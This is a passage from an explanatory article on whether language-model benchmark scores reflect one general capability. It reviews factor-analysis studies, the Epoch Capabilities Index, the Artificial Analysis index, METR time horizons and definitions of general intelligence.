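In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. By adulthood the two abilities correlate because each has strengthened the other.

All three accounts predict positive correlations, so the correlations can't show which is right. A general factor calculated from test scores summarises them, but whether it also causes them is a separate question. A price index, for example, summarises thousands of prices without making any of them rise. Thomson and van der Maas could accept g as a summary while denying that it is a cause. Whether or not it is a cause, g is useful because it predicts educational attainment and job performance.

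The same choice arises for language models. Krakauer suggests that a shared way of processing information, such as the transformer design that nearly all these models use, would be closer to Spearman's common cause. Shared training text, or a general tendency for newer models to be better, would explain the correlations without a common cause of that kind. Thomson's account also applies easily, because most benchmarks require a model to understand a question, follow instructions and put the answer in the right form.

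### How one component comes to dominate

Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of test scores that varies most across test-takers. Analysts usually rescale each test's scores first so that their variance is 1. Five tests then have a total variance of 5, and each component's eigenvalue is how much of that total the component accounts for.

Suppose that every pair of the five tests correlates at 0.8. The first component weights all the tests equally, and its eigenvalue is

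1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2

If five tests have scores standardised to a variance of 1, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.8, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 1 + (4 × 0.8) = 4.2. The 1 is a test's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlations with the other four. The component accounts for 4.2/5, or 84%, of the total variance. The remaining four components have eigenvalues of 0.2 and account for 4% each. The 84% is calculated entirely from the correlations, so it adds no information to them. With correlations of 0.5, the figure would be 60%.

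Factor analysis is a related method that is meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each one, including measurement error. In this example, a single factor explains all the correlations if each test correlates with it at √0.8, or about 0.89. The factor then accounts for 80% of the total variance but 100% of the common variance, the part the tests share. The same scores can therefore give 84%, 80% or 100%, depending on the method and on whether the percentage is of total or common variance.

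Unrelated skills can produce the same result if both improve over time, as height and vocabulary do in children. Imagine that developers release four models a year, and that average scores on a coding test and a law test both rise by 14 points a year. Each year's models cover every combination of good and bad at the two subjects:

| Year | Coding and law scores of the four models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 10, 10 and 30, 30 and 10, 30 and 30 |
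| 2 | 24 and 24, 24 and 44, 44 and 24, 44 and 44 |
| 3 | 38 and 38, 38 and 58, 58 and 38, 58 and 58 |
| 4 | 52 and 52, 52 and 72, 72 and 52, 72 and 72 |
| 5 | 66 and 66, 66 and 86, 86 and 66, 86 and 86 |

Within any year, a model's coding score doesn't help predict its law score, but across all 20 models the two scores correlate at 0.80. If five skills all correlated with one another at 0.80, the first principal component would explain 84% of the variance, the same share as before.

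Analysts can check for this by fitting a line that predicts each score from the release date, then analysing how far each model lies above or below the line. In the example, the correlation falls to zero. But if one general ability drives both scores and developers improve it every year, this adjustment also removes most of the differences in that ability. A smaller general factor after adjustment is therefore ambiguous. Any general factor that remains is more informative, because it shows how far models of the same age differ in overall performance.

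### Why the number of factors varies

Studies of language models have reported between one and eight factors. The earliest, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three. The most recent, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), found one by the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. The last column of the table shows why the studies' percentages are hard to compare.

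| Study | Models | Tests | Factors or components | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors | 33% of total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | a general factor and a narrower one | 66% of total variance |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | eight factors | – |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | five factors | 72% of common variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | one component | 90% of total variance |
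| Zhu | 96 | 12 | one factor by the chosen rule, three extracted for comparison | 74.5% of common variance |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that carries more variance than a single test (an eigenvalue above 1). It keeps too many when there are many tests and few models. If 60 models had random scores on 44 tests, about 18 factors would still pass. *From Benchmarks to Skills* used Kaiser's rule and also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance, so its eight factors are not strong evidence of eight abilities. The paper says it does not claim to have found a uniquely correct number.

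Parallel analysis is a stricter method that generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance would usually produce. In Zhu's data, the second eigenvalue was 0.91 and the threshold was 1.57, so only one factor was kept. Another common criterion, which rewards a better fit but penalises complexity, selected four factors for the same data.

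The results also depend on whether the analyst lets factors correlate. *From Benchmarks to Skills* required its eight factors to be uncorrelated. Zhu points out that this can hide a general factor, because the method has to split whatever all the tests share among several supposedly independent factors. Even so, the eight factors can describe differences that a single score hides. Two models with almost equal Arena ratings, 1,322 and 1,316, had very different profiles.

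A factor can appear only if the study includes tests that measure it. Burnell and colleagues used 27 tasks from HELM, the earlier comparison of language models, and labelled their factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The language modelling factor is based on four tests of how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text. Few benchmark comparisons include such tests, so this factor is unlikely to appear in them. The study found no separate knowledge factor, because most of the tests labelled as knowledge were grouped under comprehension and one under reasoning.

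The choice of models matters just as much. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while the next-best model scored 1.04 and most of the rest were slightly below zero. Those two models account for 78% of the variation in the reasoning scores. The factor may reflect OpenAI's early lead in training methods more than how reasoning relates to other abilities in language models generally. The three-factor solution also fitted the data poorly, as the researchers acknowledge. A second statistical method gave a similar grouping, but it used the same 29 models.

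The study did find one good reason to separate the factors. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, was correlated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) and lower language modelling scores (−0.50). If both kinds of test measured only one general ability, instruction tuning should not be linked to higher scores on one and lower scores on the other. Some of this difference is to be expected, though, because instruction tuning is meant to move a model away from predicting ordinary text.

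### A general factor, but of what?

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, so that slightly altered copies of one model wouldn't count as separate models. Among the remaining 591, scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure.

The researchers had expected to find four narrower abilities below the general one, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, but fitting that structure produced impossible values. They settled on a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

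This figure is higher than in people partly because language models take tests with hundreds or thousands of questions and don't get tired, so their scores contain less random error. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The choice of tests probably also raised the overall figure. Nine of the 12 were assembled from parts of MMLU, and the three tests on ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99. Tests this similar would strengthen a common factor even if models' abilities were quite separate.

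Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and say it remains unclear whether it represents intelligence or achievement, meaning learned knowledge and skill. Krakauer describes them as concluding that it represents achievement and not intelligence, which is more definite than what they wrote. Their tests could hardly settle the question, because two of the three meant to measure fluid reasoning were mathematics tests that a well-trained model could answer with familiar methods, and none of the three used unfamiliar visual patterns like those in ARC.

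### Does the factor just measure size?

Larger models usually do better, so a general factor might be an indirect measure of size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradual after that. Burnell and colleagues found that size correlated with all three of their factors, most strongly with comprehension (0.70).

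Kearns argued that the general factor is an artefact of model size, based on the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice problems that range from logic puzzles to recognising sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns included size in the analysis, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

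However, the new analysis also stretched both ends of the percentage scale, because scores bunch up near the top. In a simple version of this transformation, a rise from 95% to 99% counts for about four times as much as one from 50% to 60%. When Kearns ran the analysis with the stretched scores but without size, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. These were almost the same as with size included, so the stretching alone was enough to break up the dominant factor.

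When Zhu applied a similar transformation to a different set of scores, the largest factor's share rose instead, from 74.5% to 91.8%. These shares depend so much on technical choices that neither study can establish how dominant the general factor is.

In a simpler calculation, Kearns removed the effect of model size from each task. This reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about as strong as the average correlation between people's test scores. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but models also differ in general performance for other reasons.

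The factor could be real even if it closely matched model size. Lorries with larger engines can pull heavier loads up any hill, and their power is real even though it depends on engine size. Adding parameters might give a model a general ability that helps on every test, or it might improve many separate abilities at once, and either would produce a factor that tracks size.

### Krakauer: the rise and fall of a general factor

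Developers often keep the size of their best models secret, so recent studies have adjusted for release date instead. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, mostly from developers' own reports. Fewer than half of the possible scores were available. The main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

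The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer removed this trend, the first component still accounted for 77%. All ten correlations remained positive and averaged 0.71, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, since (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5 is 77%. Newer models being better overall therefore can't account for most of the shared variation on these five benchmarks. A model that was unusually good at mathematics for its release date was usually also good at programming and science questions for its date.

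Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers specialised. To show this, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond because fewer models had scores for it.

| Release period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
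| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

A second component appears in the last period, which includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Krakauer interprets this component as separating models that search deeply for solutions from those that recall a lot of information. This would fit the jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores at about the same time.

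But the last period has only four models, which is far too few to establish a second dimension. If four models had completely unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average, and the second would often have an eigenvalue above 1. The eigenvalue of 1.88 reported for the second component is also too high, because four tests have a total variance of 4 and the first component explains 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44. Krakauer accepts that the second dimension is only suggestive. In every period and combination of benchmarks with enough data for parallel analysis, only one component passed.

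The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is also uncertain. Krakauer attributes it to real specialisation, arguing that models within one period are too close in age for release date to matter. But the second period lasted more than a year and ran from weak models such as Llama 2 to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, while the third lasted about six months. The second period's wider range of models could by itself have made the general factor look stronger.

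Krakauer then subtracted the first component from the scores of the 19 models. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of trade-offs, in which models get better at one thing at the expense of another. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. If five tests are equally correlated, subtracting their average leaves each model with scores that add up to zero, so a model above zero on one test must be below zero on at least one other. The expected correlation is then −1/4, close to Krakauer's average.

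Pairs that depart from this value may still be meaningful. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which may reflect a division between the hardest problems and more routine ones. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was unstable, falling from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, with seven models in each.

### Zhu: one factor, but more than one useful number

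Zhu studied much newer models and, unusually, fixed the hypotheses before the analysis. The data come from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The company had tested all the models under the same conditions, so differences between laboratories' methods could not affect the scores. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks. The same model at two effort settings counts as two configurations.

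Eight of the benchmarks test knowledge, science, coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu classes the other four as economic because they are meant to resemble paid work. These include GDPval, in which judges compare the results of professional tasks, and a test in which models carry out banking requests. Companies may choose a model based on these scores, so Zhu wanted to know whether they measure anything the other eight do not.

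All 12 benchmarks correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis kept one factor. A single extracted factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to get a meaningful percentage. The first accounted for 74.5%. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor.

After Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just short of the fall of at least 15 points that Zhu had predicted. The 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are consistent with no change. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24.1 points, from 90.2% to about 66%. In both analyses, the first factor still accounted for more than half of the common variance.

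The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the date adjustment. When Zhu extracted three anyway, all four economic benchmarks fell mainly on the same one, but so did a set of hard programming tasks and AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall. Because this factor groups banking tasks with recalling facts, it is hard to describe as economic ability.

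Zhu then tested whether several factors could predict a hidden score better than one number could. For each economic benchmark in turn, Zhu hid its scores and summarised each model's results on the other 11, either as a plain average or as three factor scores. Zhu used four-fifths of the configurations to fit a statistical model relating these summaries to the hidden scores, then used it to predict the scores of the remaining fifth. Zhu recalculated the factors each time without the configurations to be predicted, so their results could not leak into the predictions.

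The plain average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5). The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth. The three factors therefore contain some useful information that one average leaves out, even though the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own.

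This result came from ridge regression, which predicts a score by adding up weighted inputs. A similar linear method gave almost the same improvement. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which split models into groups by checking a series of conditions, such as whether a factor score exceeds some value. With both, the three factors gave worse predictions than the plain average on all four benchmarks. They increased the average squared error by 0.23 and 0.18, several times the gain from ridge regression.

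Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they made the most accurate predictions. That is reasonable, since decision trees can be poor at combining several overlapping measurements with only 96 examples. But the original plan did not specify which method would decide the question, and a different choice would have reversed the answer.

Three factors could also beat the average even if only one ability exists. The average gives all 11 benchmarks equal weight, including noisy or less relevant ones, while ridge regression on three factor scores can indirectly give more weight to the benchmarks that best predict the hidden benchmark. A single index with better weights might close the gap. Zhu tested the first factor by itself, but that test doesn't answer the objection. The factor explained only 11% of the variation, far less than the plain average, and a good measure of general ability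 would do better.

The three factors also predicted most of the non-economic benchmarks slightly better than the average did, so their advantage is not specific to paid work. Zhu takes this as a reason to keep publishing separate scores for every kind of benchmark. Separate scores should matter most when choosing between models released at about the same time, because comparing those models removes much of the general improvement that makes newer models look better at everything.

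## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale fitted to many benchmarks

Zhu could summarise models with a plain average because they had all been tested on the same benchmarks. Most benchmark data have many gaps. Older models have scores on tests that have since saturated, newer models have scores on tests that didn't exist a few years ago, and two models may have no test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI launched in 2025, estimates how hard each benchmark is, which lets it place such models on one scale.

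### Linking models that share no test

The method is an item response model with whole benchmarks in place of questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and linked them with a logistic curve:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

As before, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is the benchmark's discrimination value. A model one unit above the difficulty should score 73% if the slope is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

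Suppose models A and B have never taken the same benchmark, but a third model, C, has taken one with each of them:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | – |
| Model C | 88% | 27% |
| Model B | – | 50% |

If both slopes are 1, A is one unit above the difficulty of X and C is two units above it, so C is one unit ahead of A. On Y, C is one unit below the difficulty and B is level with it, so B is one unit ahead of C and two ahead of A. If Y had a slope of 2 instead, C's score of 27% would put C only half a unit below Y's difficulty, and B's lead over A would shrink to 1.5 units.

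One model shared between two benchmarks isn't enough to estimate their slopes, so the method needs many such overlaps. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

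The zero point and the size of a unit are again arbitrary. The paper gives WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model that scores 140 is halfway between those two, but calling a model that scores 150 "50% more capable" than one that scores 100 would be meaningless.

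### What the index has been used for

A single capability score per model reproduces most benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted curves explained an average of 81% of the variation. Ho and colleagues fitted the curves to these same scores, so this figure doesn't measure how well the method would predict new results.

The index is mainly used to track progress over periods longer than the life of a single benchmark. In the paper's data, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate seems to have almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but the method used to detect this change also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with steady progress.

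Ho and colleagues also combined the capabilities with estimates of the computing used in training. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year as developers improved their methods. This estimate relies on three families of Llama models to measure how much extra computing helps, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

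The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Epoch AI had earlier given Astra 166. Because the index fits all the data together, a model's score can change when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested that model.

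In the same month, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model instead of one best value. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents this as a better-justified way to express uncertainty and compare models directly. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. "More capable" here means higher on the fitted scale, so these chances depend on the assumption that a single scale is appropriate.

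ECI scores may also depend on how analysts handle perfect benchmark scores, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so an analyst has to replace a perfect score with something slightly lower. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 99% corresponds to a capability 4.6 units above the difficulty, and 99.9% to one 6.9 units above. The choice of replacement will affect more models as more benchmarks saturate.

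### Averages with chosen weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler kind of composite. Artificial Analysis runs every model on the same tests, multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds them up. Version 5.0.1, in use in November 2026, has nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%:

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, workflows across office software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long professional documents (5%) |
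| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source programs (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific command-line tasks (15%); CritPt v2, problems answered with numbers, formulas or code (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual recall (10% for accuracy, 5% for a low hallucination rate); HLE-Diamond, expert questions (10%) |

The weights can decide which model comes first. Suppose A scores 90 on a test of rule induction and 60 on a test of knowledge, while B scores 70 and 85:

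| Weighting | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 75 | 77.5 |
| Induction counts double | 80 | 75 |

A overtakes B once induction makes up more than five-ninths (about 56%) of the total. The right weight depends on what someone wants the model for, so more testing wouldn't reveal it.

The index also depends on how each component is scored. A model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would have a hallucination rate of zero and receive all five points available for it. A model would have to answer half the questions correctly to earn five points for accuracy. AA-Briefcase produces ratings from comparisons between models, which Artificial Analysis converts to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The divisor affects how much a lead in ratings adds to the index. With a divisor of 2,000, a 200-point lead adds 1.5 points.

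An average can also hide how unevenly a model performs across areas. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

ECI has no hand-set weights, but the choice of benchmarks has much the same effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Unlike an average, ECI also stretches the ends of the percentage scale, as Kearns's analysis did, so a gain near 100% counts for more than an equal gain near 50%. The gain near 100% is also less certain, because small errors matter more there.

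The average is easier to check, and adding a new model doesn't usually change the other models' scores. ECI is better suited to historical comparisons because it can use a model's old results after everyone has stopped running that model.

### Measuring capability in human working time

Neither a score of 174 on ECI nor one of 26 on the Artificial Analysis index says what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead reports a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks and fits another logistic curve:

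chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log task time)))

With a slope of 1 and natural logarithms, this simplifies to horizon / (horizon + task time). A model with a four-hour horizon would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The hours are how long the tasks take people, and the model itself may take minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

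Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. A similar line based only on GPQA Diamond explained 75%. At ECI's launch, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth on ECI and exponential growth in time horizons can reflect the same progress.

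METR's unit is easier to understand than ECI's, but it covers a narrower range of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any task that takes a person 27 hours.

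The human times are also uncertain. METR averaged only successful human attempts, which makes a hard task look shorter than it is for people in general. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

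The doubling time is more reliable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every horizon is too, but the growth rate is unaffected. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had used stronger testers for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data.

Longer tasks also make the scale expensive to extend. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

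Estimating horizons from ECI scores takes less work than measuring them, but it goes beyond the data that established the link. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with figures from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap makes the estimates a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job a model can do. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because everyday work at these companies is messier than those tasks.

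### A second component, and two explanations of the first

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also examines what a single number leaves out, by applying principal component analysis to the scores behind ECI. The first component accounts for about half the variance and gives positive, fairly even weights to its main benchmarks, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. That share is much less than the 90% Krakauer found, presumably because Krakauer used only five tests, while Epoch AI's set also covers video, computer use and long games.

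The second component is much weaker, and only borderline significant when compared with components from random data. It gives positive weights to tests of carrying out tasks on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It gives negative weights to visual tests such as VideoMME (−0.35) and to the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness".

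The analysis needed a complete table, so Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models. This could exaggerate the resemblance between models from the same company. But a similar difference appears in more recent scores. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, with an overall score of 166 at the time. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher for software (167). The subject scores use the same scale as the overall score, so Astra's 170 means it did as well in mathematics as expected of a model scoring 170 overall.

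Epoch AI offers two explanations for the much larger first component. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and every score rises when developers improve it. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and each takes different work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on every ability.

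AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they soon outperformed programs built for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic focused on making its models good at programming and computer tasks, and this did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would need less if one ability carried over to everything. But they might buy this material even if training on it also improved unrelated skills.

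To test the two explanations, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and is absent from the training data. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would support the deep explanation, because no developer would have worked on the skill directly. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. The best-known unusual benchmarks also may not be typical, because tests on which leading models do badly attract the most attention. ARC-AGI-3, for example, became famous for models' low early scores, and outsiders can't tell how much later models had practised on similar games.

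The answer matters for forecasting because, if the contingent explanation is right, models can keep improving at everything only while developers have the resources to work on each skill separately.

### Are equal steps really equal?

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise in the index from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that these equal steps come from the choice of curve. The logistic curve makes the distance from 27% to 50% one unit and from 50% to 88% two units. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores just as well and give different distances. IQ has the same problem because traditional tests rank people and then spread the ranks along a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by definition.

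A unit of capability has no fixed meaning even in terms of benchmark results, because its effect depends on the benchmark's slope. One extra unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2.

Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so most of the information is in the order. The objection is more damaging to claims about the size of a particular advance. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. In minutes, that update was a larger advance than all previous AI progress combined, but it was also an advance of 1.3 doublings, or six to seven ECI points by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. Nothing in the data shows which description is closer to a true amount of capability.

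Epoch AI argues that comparisons within the scale are still informative, since a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. This is reasonable if the benchmarks stay comparable over time, but they may not.

### Tests chosen because current models fail them

Benchmark makers want tests that separate the best current models, so they replace saturated tests and build new ones around what models are starting to do. Lewis suggests that this could have produced the apparent acceleration in 2024. Many of the benchmarks released from that year on test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. As the mix of tests shifts towards what new models do best, the shift can appear on the fitted scale as faster growth in general capability.

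The fitted slopes are consistent with this. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, so they separate models more sharply. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and reasoning models may simply have been a large advance.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several measures and finds an acceleration in ECI, in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizon. It finds none in WeirdML, but this single benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Lewis replies that the agreement between ECI and METR may have a shared cause. METR's original tasks combined very short software actions with longer projects. A project succeeds only if many steps go right, so a small improvement at each step can produce a large improvement overall. Progress would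 therefore seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration may be limited to programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. The acceleration could therefore be real without extending to general capability.

### People on the same line

People fit poorly on a scale built for language models. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people without specialist training score about 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best models had reached about 95% by August 2026. On VPCT, a test of simple visual physics, most people score almost perfectly and many models do badly. ECI's formula can't represent both results, because a model that scores higher than a person on one benchmark must have the higher capability, and so should score higher on every other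 benchmark.

In 2026 a group of researchers tried to put people and models on the same index by adding groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. To make one scale work, they left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including VPCT and the ARC puzzles. This avoids the contradiction by removing tests on which people tend to do best, so it makes the models look unfairly good.

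Their next version, from late August 2026, replaces the single capability with four. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and the weighted sum takes the place of capability in the formula, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. This version predicted left-out scores much better than the single scale did. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

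| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | long software and office tasks | about level with skilled generalists |
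| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | unclear, because no leading models had been tested |

These axes depend on two assumptions as well as the data. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different solutions until the researchers assumed that each new model in a family is probably better than the last, and that experts are at least as good as average people at every ability. The second assumption is questionable for grid puzzles, since a chemistry degree doesn't obviously help with them. It also partly determines how far ahead of the models the experts appear.

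Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below the average person in fluid intelligence. The estimates also predate GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks that define that axis.

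## "A Definition of AGI": a percentage score based on a theory of human abilities

The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis index both start from existing benchmarks. Researchers can also define general intelligence first and derive a score from the definition, as Chollet did when he defined it as efficient learning. Two other attempts at this are a 2007 mathematical formula that makes no reference to people and a 2025 percentage that uses human abilities as its standard.

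### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Their formula is

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

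V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts eight times as much as one that takes 13.

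Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 as the next one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the principle. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it does well in only one fairly complex environment.

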